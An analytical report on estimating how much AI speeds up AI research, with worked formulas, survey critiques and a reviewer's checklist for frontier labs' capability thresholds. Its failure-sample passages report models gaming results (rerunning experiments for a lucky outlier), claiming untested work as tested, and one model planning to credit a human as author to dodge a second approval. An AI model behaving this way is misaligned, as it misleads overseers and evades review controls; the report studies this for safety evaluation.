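Kwa guesses that research would go twice as fast if staff worked about 3.5x as fast. This is lower than Redwood's 5.3x, despite the same exponent, because he leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. He estimates a 2.83x speedup for Anthropic's researchers based on their code output, which would make algorithmic research about 1.77x as fast. With larger training runs included, overall progress would be about 1.5x as fast.

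The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a detailed forecast of how AI could automate AI research, falls between Redwood's view and Anthropic's. According to Redwood, doubling the pace of progress in that model would take about 8x serial labour acceleration, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.44.

The table gives the progress multiplier for three values of s. The middle value, 2.7x, is the 4x claim corrected for an error as large as the one in METR's first trial.

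| Labour exponent | Source of exponent | s = 1.55 | s = 2.7 | s = 4 | s needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Implied by doubling at 40x | 1.08x | 1.19x | 1.28x | 40x |
| 0.30 | Redwood's low alternative | 1.09x | 1.23x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.44 | Implied by doubling at 8x | 1.14x | 1.37x | 1.56x | 8x |
| 0.55 | Redwood's best guess | 1.18x | 1.48x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.70 | Redwood's high alternative | 1.24x | 1.67x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

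METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, and that AI was probably behind most of the speedup. This allows a rough check on the exponent. If AI's help accounted for a 1.5x multiplier, an exponent of 0.55 would mean that AI accelerated staff's serial labour by about 2.8x. An exponent of 0.25 would require more than 9x, which is hard to believe when staff had reported 4x in the spring. However, newer models may have raised uplift a great deal since then, and progress on clearly defined tasks may overstate general progress.

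### Whether people can make up for scarce compute

Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, pick the most promising ones and learn more from small tests that use little compute. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers still have to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic gives this as a reason why uplift doesn't translate directly into progress.

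Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general version of Redwood's formula is

pace of algorithmic progress = [0.55 × s^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45 × c^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, staff can replace compute fairly easily. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute limits what staff can achieve, however fast they become.

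Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58. When they allowed for the growing size of the best models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive, the estimate fell to about zero.

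In the general formula, a 4x speedup of staff gives a progress multiplier of nearly 2x if σ = 2.58. If σ = 0, the multiplier would be 1x, because faster staff would not speed up progress without more compute.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption effectively keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate uses better data, but allowing for model size changed the result, which should not have happened if the equation behind that estimate were right.

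Evidence from other industries suggests something in between. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that inputs elsewhere in the economy often limit each other. Epoch AI's example is an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, the general formula implies that a 4x staff speedup makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress takes a speedup of about 8x. Even with infinitely fast staff, progress would be only about 4.6 times as fast. AI research may differ greatly from manufacturing, but the calculation shows that a 4x staff speedup can speed up progress a lot even when the pace of progress has a firm upper limit.

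Forecasters disagree about how soon the limit would matter. In the AI Futures Project's model, further automation of coding helps less and less as experiments run short of compute. One of the project's forecasters notes that a company with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs less compute, a possibility the model leaves out. METR uses a Cobb-Douglas function for its simpler model, partly because the ratio of labour to compute would change by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period the model covers, too little for the choice of function to affect the results much.

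Companies are also buying more chips. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which makes algorithmic research about 1.6 times as fast each year if the exponent on compute is 0.45. If compute grew eightfold in two years while serial labour acceleration reached 3.5x, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two. Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, so a company could stay below it even if its research became several times faster.

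### Whether the 4x belongs in the formula

The formula requires serial labour acceleration, but Anthropic's survey asked about output on projects that staff would have worked on anyway. Redwood Research thinks reasonably informed employees who have considered serial labour acceleration in detail would put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than staff reported, because many of them may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question.

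A mismatch of this kind could explain some of the dispute over doubling. Suppose the survey always overstates serial labour acceleration by the same factor as in Redwood's guess, 4 ÷ 1.55, or about 2.6. Even with Redwood's exponent, progress would then double only when staff reported about 14x. If the overstatement grew with uplift, so that the true figure was always the reported one to the power of 0.32, staff would have to report nearly 200x. Anthropic's 40x lies between the two, so it might reflect doubts about the survey. But Anthropic justified its conclusion by how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, which suggests that it instead believes labour matters little.

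Confusing serial labour acceleration (the same staff working faster) with parallel labour acceleration (more staff working side by side) would cause a different error. METR's model has a labour share of 0.12 to 0.35, but it treats AI's help as extra staff working in parallel. Epoch AI points out that the tools for dividing and coordinating work limit how much research effort a project can absorb at once. If four times as many staff were as useful as the existing staff working twice as fast, Redwood's 0.55 would be equivalent to 0.275 for parallel labour, which is within METR's range. A company with a parallel labour acceleration of 4x would then have a progress multiplier of about 1.3x, whereas putting 4x into Redwood's formula would give 1.76x.

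### How errors in self-reports carry through

Suppose staff report 4x and the true serial labour acceleration is 2.7x. With an exponent of 0.55, the progress multiplier is 1.48x, not the 1.76x implied by the reports. The reported acceleration is about 1.5 times the true one, but the implied multiplier is only about 1.2 times the true one. The error shrinks because the exponent is below 1 and because a third of progress doesn't depend on staff.

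The error is much larger if we measure only the extra progress that AI brings, which is the part of the multiplier above 1x. If the true uplift is 1.55x, AI adds 18% to the pace of progress instead of the 76% that the reports imply. Overestimating uplift by a factor of 2.6 here means overestimating AI's contribution to progress by a factor of more than four.

A steady bias may matter less when forecasters want to know how quickly uplift is growing. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project noted that uplift reported by Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The forecasters thought staff probably overestimated their uplift, but argued that this would not change the growth rate much unless the bias had increased. That holds if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. But if they exaggerate the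 whole multiplier by a factor of 1.2, the true figures are 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain grew about 56-fold. The two surveys also covered different kinds of people, since the earlier figure came from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. One of the forecasters assumed slower growth than the surveys implied and put current coding uplift at 2x. He or she had also considered METR's second trial and a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour.

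An error in the exponent can matter more than an error in the self-reports. With an exponent of 0.3, a true 4x uplift has the same effect on progress as a 2.1x uplift would with 0.55. Staff would therefore have to overstate their uplift by a factor of about 1.9 to cause as large an error as using 0.55 when the right exponent is 0.3. The overestimate in METR's first trial was smaller, a factor of about 1.5.

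At low uplift, the exponent hardly matters. If s is really 1.55, exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 give multipliers between 1.09x and 1.24x, all far from a doubling. An evaluator with good evidence that uplift is this low can conclude that progress has not doubled without settling how much compute limits research. At 4x, the same exponents give multipliers between 1.34x and 2.09x, so even a perfectly accurate survey could not show whether progress had doubled.

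## Judging a lab's case that a threshold has not been reached

A survey of uplift can't settle whether AI progress has doubled, so a company that says its model has not reached an AI research threshold also needs other evidence. Most of that evidence comes from inside the company. A reviewer needs to know whether the evidence is relevant to the threshold as written, and whether it would have looked different if the model had crossed that threshold.

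### Where the companies draw the line

In June 2026, Anthropic described two ways a model could reach its threshold. The first is if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is if AI progress accelerates dramatically, for example by doubling, and the automation of AI research is the likely cause. The older wording, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.6, was about the job of a single junior researcher.

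Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the loop it fears most, which would have the effect of scaling up AI development between a thousand and ten billion times within a year, so a doubling would be an early warning.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. Its "Critical" level is for AI that can improve itself without people. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for speeding up AI research and for automating it.

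| Company and date of wording | Replacing researchers | Speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers | About twice the pace of progress, because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical: a research agent better than human scientists | High: a mid-career assistant for everyone. Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
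| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any Google team that works on improving AI | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, a company would pass Anthropic's threshold but not reach OpenAI's Critical level. A company could also reach OpenAI's High level with almost no change in the pace of progress, because that level is defined by the help researchers get rather than by how much that help speeds up progress.

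In 2025, OpenAI mainly tested its models on research work, such as reproducing published papers and making code changes that its own engineers had already made. Google DeepMind compared its Gemini models with human experts on research engineering tasks. Anthropic's record is the most useful for studying self-reports, because the company has based threshold decisions on them and outsiders have reviewed the results.

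### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic messaged the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

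METR reviewed this argument with access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations, and published its review in May 2026. It graded each objection by how much it mattered to the conclusion, and gave none the highest grade, "critical".

| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every probability below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may not be calibrated about AI's effect on their work | Significant |
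| AI could dramatically accelerate AI research without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| The risk report counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording could encourage answers that rule the threshold out | Minor |
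| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor |

The 50% problem alone makes the survey nearly useless for showing that a risk is very low. Anthropic would have recorded the same answers whether every respondent privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

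The selective follow-up deserves more weight than a minor grade suggests. Suppose six of 16 people think replacement is likely. Two of them misread the question and tick "unlikely", while two of the other ten make the opposite mistake, so the count is still six. If the company then talks only to the people who ticked "likely", it finds the two mistakes among them but misses the other two, and the count falls to four. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but one-sided follow-up can bias the count even without pressure.

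The missing answer came from one of those five. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the person never directly said that the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer the question.

METR thought it reasonable to tell staff what the survey was for, and the survey's opening line stated that the answers would help rule stronger safeguards "out or in". But the title named the safeguard level at issue, and a table covered capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see. The framing, the follow-up and the missing answer could each have had only a small effect, but all three would make the model look less capable, so their effects add up.

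METR's main doubt about calibration was whether people could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better tools. The survey asked employees to forecast what the model could do after three months of engineering by other people, but a typical employee knows only what it has done recently.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Anthropic had privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model, examples of its mistakes and results from a capability index. METR counted these as meaningful evidence, but they were not enough by themselves. METR also relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in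 the risk report.

Anthropic did not have those months of public use to draw on when it released the model in February. METR sent Anthropic the final versions of its review on April 27, two months after staff first started using the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. An outside review on this schedule can find faults in a company's reasoning, but it comes too late to affect the release, and this one didn't cover Mythos Preview, the model that mattered most by then.

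METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", so it dropped those two objections. METR recommends reading the original. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version, and it made no redactions. In future reviews, METR wants the company to be able to redact text but not to veto publication.

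### When the trend bends upwards

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't talk to them this time.

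That makes the first answers to the two surveys roughly comparable. Five of 16 people, or 31%, had declined to call replacement by Opus 4.6 unlikely. For Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, it was five of 18, or 28%, if the one and the four were different people. The samples are too small to rule out a real rise in staff opinion, but people's idea of what a junior researcher does may instead have shifted as AI took over the easier parts. If so, the survey results could stay just as reassuring while the models improved.

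The main evidence was the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying its safety policy. The officer based this judgement on talking to employees and watching how research was going. To give outsiders some idea of that basis, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, after speeding up a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. This would be worrying behaviour in a human researcher. But Anthropic found the examples by searching internal complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model behaved this way.

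Anthropic also introduced a measure of its capability trend, the Anthropic ECI, which adapts an index by Epoch AI. It combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, using a statistical model that places the difficulty of tests and the ability of models on one scale. Passing hard tests that most models fail raises a model's score much more than passing easy ones. Anthropic then fits one straight line to the scores of its older leading models and another to those of its recent ones, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

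For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Anthropic had presented the measure as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI by showing that there was no acceleration at all. Since the ratio indicated that there was, Anthropic's case then depended on showing that AI had not caused it, and the company gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct reason was that the people behind the advances had told it in interviews that they made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that this was also the reason it could least support in public, though it gave some outside reviewers more detail. The interviews are also self-reports. If people tend to remember an AI's ideas as their own, as some experiments on memory suggest, the interviewees could have understated AI's part in their discoveries. Records from the time, such as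 transcripts and early drafts, would be a better check than memory.

Anthropic also argued that the trend reflects help from earlier models, so it doesn't count against the model under review. Redwood Research thought this argument was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. Redwood considered this a minor to moderate problem.

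Third, Anthropic thought the 4x uplift was far too small to double the pace of progress. This judgment depends on a conversion from uplift to pace of progress that Anthropic has not published.

The last concerned early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries. In some cases, the model had competently carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit became less clear once Anthropic reconstructed the full timeline. The company acknowledged that it had followed up only on claims in the model's favour. It did not look for cases where staff had credited a colleague with something the model contributed. Anthropic's follow-up of the Opus 4.6 survey had the same flaw.

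An outside tester gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. The task suited AI unusually well because it was easy to tell whether an idea had worked. However, the model was also short of time and might have done better with more.

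Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. That seems a fair statement of belief, but outsiders were least able to check the reasons that mattered most.

### Cases that rest on earlier cases

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic published more about the uplift survey, which still concerned Mythos Preview, and explained that the 4x referred to projects staff would have worked on anyway. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz points out an "extreme gap" between the answers that a replacement was already here and that one was likely within three months. A company can learn something from such forecasts if it asks the same people three months later whether the replacement had arrived.

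Anthropic needed little new argument for Opus 4.7 because it judged that neither that model nor its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, was more capable than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was below the threshold, the other two must be as well. This reasoning holds as long as they are also no better at research, but any mistake about Mythos Preview carries over to both later decisions.

Claude Mythos 5 did advance the frontier in June 2026, so Anthropic assessed it directly. This time Anthropic gave no survey figures and relied on staff experience with the model, more examples of failures, the capability trend and internal measures of acceleration, most of which it kept private for competitive reasons. Anthropic said these measures showed a meaningful speedup, though well short of a doubling, and that the speedup was greater in carrying out engineering work than in research judgement.

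The evidence of failures was better than before because it came from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of these, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't, and in 9 it tried to get around a block. In one session, it planned to list a human as the author of its code so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it.

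The largest of these groups still makes up less than 5% of the sample. Nobody has published a comparable count for Anthropic's human researchers, who also guess and sometimes say they have tested things they haven't. Without one, a reader can tell that the model makes errors a good colleague wouldn't, but not whether it makes enough of them to prevent a large acceleration.

Anthropic also argued that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. If AI-driven gains were compounding, the newer model should have been further above it. The index is too imprecise to test this over two months. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview's 158.9, and each score has a confidence interval seven or eight points wide. If the errors are independent, the true difference could be from about −3 to 8 points. Mowshowitz takes 1.5 points to be about a month of progress,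 so two months would add 3 points at the usual pace and 6 at double the pace, both within that range.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It believed that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. Anthropic correctly took this as consistent with its own conclusion, but METR's statement is about replacing researchers, and a model that can't fully automate their work could still make them much faster.

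While assessing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its research tasks had run on different types of processor for different models. When it repeated the task on the same hardware, the scores of several earlier models rose by more than 40%. This didn't affect the decision, because Anthropic had stopped relying on those tests. But it shows why a reviewer should question a company's automatically scored results too.

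### Less room below the threshold

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic's position was that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company still called the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less conviction.

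The report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release it. An unreleased model can still speed up the company's research, so a reviewer who looks only at public models may be assessing the wrong one.

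To replace its saturated tests, Anthropic had built CoBench from problems its own staff had already solved. The test measures how often a model can find the root cause, and Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mowshowitz gives the scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff | 85% |

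CoBench improves on the earlier surveys because Anthropic named the score that would worry it. It is also closer to real research than speeding up a standard piece of code. But finding a root cause is only part of a researcher's job, and these scores give no reason to set the line at 85% rather than 75%.

Mythos 5 did worse on CoBench than Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that were easiest for Mythos Preview. On the capability index, Mythos 5 scored higher. The CoBench difference may be due to chance, but a model can be more capable than the last one on some measures and not on others. This matters for every case that relies on an earlier case.

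By this time, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers thought that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. That forecast would have been close to decisive under the threshold Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, but it isn't under the new one, which also requires that the company be able to replace its senior researchers. Anthropic had good reasons for the change, since doubling the pace of progress is closer to the danger than replacing one junior employee. But Mowshowitz argues that a company should honour its thresholds even when it thinks a particular crossing is harmless, because otherwise it will find reasons to move them whenever it wants to release something.

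Anthropic published the August report without an outside review. The trust that helps oversee the company had the power to ask for one but had not used it.

### Two questions that can err in opposite directions

Anthropic has asked its staff how much its models raise their productivity and whether the models could replace a junior colleague. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the 16 respondents estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or 2x. After follow-up, none of the 15 who answered the second question thought the model likely to replace a junior colleague within three months. For Mythos Preview, staff reported being about 4x as productive, and one in 18 saw the model as a replacement for a junior colleague.

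Both sets of answers can be accurate. If AI does three quarters of someone's work instantly and can't do the rest at all, that person works four times as fast, but it still can't replace them. This is why METR objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration. In its example, AI carries out all the engineering, experiments and analysis, while people only choose the direction.

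The answers may also be wrong in different ways. Answers to "How much faster are you?" may overstate the model's contribution, both for the reasons that produce a perception gap and because people count optional work. Answers to "Could it replace a colleague?" may understate it, because a single memorable failure is enough for a no, and models fail in ways that look absurd to an expert. People may also picture the job as it is now, including parts that a team built around AI would no longer need. They may be reluctant to say yes, since that could lead to restrictions on a tool they like or imply that a colleague is dispensable.

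Researchers have measured the perception gap directly, at least in METR's first trial. Nobody has done the same for judgements about replacement, so the claim that these are too low is only a reasonable suspicion. Someone who has just watched a model write a week's code in an hour could easily make the opposite mistake by forgetting everything else the job involves.

If an estimate tends to run high but still comes out below a threshold, it is good evidence that the threshold has not been reached. The median staff estimate for Opus 4.6 was 2x. Even with the highest labour exponent that Redwood considers plausible, a true 2x would make AI progress only about 1.4 times as fast. If staff were exaggerating, the real figure was lower still. This was a better argument against a doubling of the pace of progress than anything in the replacement survey, although Anthropic had reason to ask about replacement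 because its threshold at the time was based on it.

The argument no longer works for Mythos Preview, because with the same exponent, the 4x speedup that staff reported implies about 2.1 times the pace of progress. Anthropic could conclude that the threshold had not been reached only by assuming that staff exaggerated or that progress depends less on their speed, and it had to defend those assumptions separately.

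Senior managers may give a third answer. In a podcast released in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He was estimating the effect on the whole development process, while the staff were estimating the effect on their own output, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a reviewer who saw only one of them would judge the company very differently from a reviewer who saw only the other.

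### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Find the exact wording of the threshold and its date.** Compare it with the version it replaced. If the company changed it recently, work out which of its models would have crossed the old line.
2. **Match each piece of evidence to a route.** Evidence that AI can't replace researchers says little about acceleration, and a steady pace of progress doesn't show that AI couldn't replace them.
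3. **Ask what result would have changed the decision.** The company should be able to name it, preferably from a document written before the results came in.
4. **Recount the survey from the first answers.** Include the blanks and the answers that people later changed. Look at the lowest option on the form and ask whether it is low enough to support the company's conclusion.
5. **Talk to people on both sides.** If the company questioned only those who gave worrying answers, pick some of the others at random and ask them what they meant.
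6. **Find out how well respondents knew the model.** Ask how many days they had used it, on what work and with which tools. Be especially careful with forecasts about tools that don't exist yet.
7. **Try the reported uplift with several labour exponents.** If the result stays below the threshold with all of them, there is no need to settle which is right. If it doesn't, ask for the company's own conversion, in private if necessary.
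8. **Check who caused an acceleration.** Start from transcripts and drafts made at the time, and interview people afterwards. Look for AI contributions that nobody claimed as well as claims that shrank.
9. **Trace an inherited case back to the model that was actually assessed.** Then compare the two models on research work, not only on a general index.
10. **Ask about unreleased models.** The one that staff use every day may be stronger than anything the public has seen.
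11. **Reach two verdicts.** Decide what the company's evidence would support by itself, then what everything you know supports. METR disagreed with Anthropic on the first and agreed on the second.
12. **Disclose the limits of the review.** Readers should know what the company withheld, who chose the evidence and whether the company could have stopped publication.

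## Making safety decisions when the estimate is uncertain

A reviewer can conclude that nobody knows whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company that built it still has to decide what to do with it. The table lists six decisions that depend on how much people think AI helps. The last column shows whether each dependence is documented or only inferred.

| Decision | If people overestimate AI's help | If people underestimate it | Link to the decision |
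|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring a threshold reached | Costly safeguards come too early | The company misses the crossing | Documented |
| Releasing a model or using it internally | Useful work waits | People get the model before safeguards are ready | Documented as one input among several |
| Setting how much people review AI's work | Reviewers check too little | The company has too few reviewers for the volume of work | Inferred |
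| Planning for AI to speed up safety work | The work finishes late | The company slows down more than it needs to | Documented as an argument, effect inferred |
| Judging help to attackers | Legitimate researchers lose access | Attackers gain a useful tool | Documented |
| Setting the pace of development | Restrictions come too early | Restrictions come too late | Figures appear in the debate, effect inferred |

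### Thresholds, releases and internal use

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, but it was less certain of this in the private version than in the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

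METR's own estimate from October is no more decisive. Its central estimate is an acceleration of 1.9x, but Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast at the central estimate, and between 1.1 and 2.5 times as fast across the range. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling caused by AI lies inside that range.

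Findings about thresholds inform release decisions but don't always determine them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking abilities, and said its safety policy did not require this. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. This is only weakly reassuring, because the current trend may already be close to a doubling.

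Internal use of a model starts before staff have any uplift to report. A survey can inform a later decision to keep using the model, but the decision to start using it has to be extrapolated from tests and earlier models. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before giving staff wide access to an early version, the first time it had held such a review.

### Human review and safety research

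Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time and leaving detailed logs of its work. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to check, while researchers lose the familiarity with the code that helps them find mistakes.

Suppose a team merges 200 changes a week, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. About 1.6 serious errors a week get through. If AI doubles the number of changes, the same reviewers have half as much time for each. If they then catch only 40% of the errors, about 4.8 a week get through, three times as many as before. A manager might hire too few reviewers after underestimating how much code AI would produce or overestimating the quality of its help.

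Nobody has shown that people who overestimate their uplift also check AI's work less. Chan and colleagues say there is little data even on how often AI's errors escape human review. A company could collect such data by having experts recheck a random sample of approved changes. It could then base the amount of review on the errors they find and the harm such errors could do, without estimating uplift. Cutting review can also weaken protection against the models themselves, since Anthropic lists code review among its safeguards for internal use.

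Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences. Pachocki also wants companies to scale up their models only as fast as their confidence in safety allows. Kahn considers the argument for building defences this way circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Whether the approach works in practice depends partly on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research.

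Suppose that before a company can safely build a certain model, it needs to do safety work that would take unaided staff 24 months. Without AI, the company would also need 24 months of capabilities research to be able to build the model, but AI has doubled the pace of that research, so it will need only 12. Safety staff report that AI makes them 3x as fast, which would get the safety work done in eight months. If the true figure is 1.5x, the safety work will take 16 months and finish four months after the company is able to build the model.

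If the company made the opposite error, assuming 1.5x when the truth was 3x, it might delay the model for four months unnecessarily.

An uplift figure from capabilities teams may not apply to safety teams. Chan and colleagues suggest safety research could be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace. A cautious plan would start with the safety work that AI helps least, and would not count on a speedup the safety team has yet to measure.

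### How much a model would help an attacker

Companies also estimate how much a model would help someone trying to cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. These estimates affect who gets access to the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company gave direct access only to vetted users and released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1, to everyone else.

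Part of the evidence comes from more than a dozen specialists, who tried Mythos Preview on weapons misuse scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model has reached the lower of its two danger levels for such weapons, so these opinions directly inform its decision about whether the model has crossed that threshold.

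Several of the specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that they might have this impression partly because people don't recognise mistakes outside their own field. If so, the ratings would be least reliable for help with unfamiliar subjects, which is the kind that matters most.

In a controlled trial, AI helped novices less than experts had expected. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete practical tasks. A random half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In a companion study, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without AI and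 5.2% with it, so four people with AI succeeded rather than the roughly 21 implied by the forecast.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the confidence interval for the measured ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

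Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The developers in METR's study hardly changed their minds after using AI, perhaps because a failed experiment is hard to overlook, whereas their tasks usually succeeded in the end.

This trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may understate the present danger. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND) reanalysed participants' conversations with AI and found that some failures came from bad advice that 2026 models no longer give.

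Results also depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners did much better on computer-based work with AI than without it, but often worse than the models alone. In a trial by Anthropic, trained biologists who used Mythos Preview made fewer serious errors in a written plan than others who had only the internet, but none of the plans was complete.

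A rating of how much time AI saves an expert can't be converted into a beginner's chance of success, which trials can measure, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Ratings are quick enough to use before a release. Trials are better evidence of what people can do, but by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, the models in it were at least six months old. A company could use ratings to decide on temporary restrictions and loosen them only after a trial with a comparable model.

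### The pace of development

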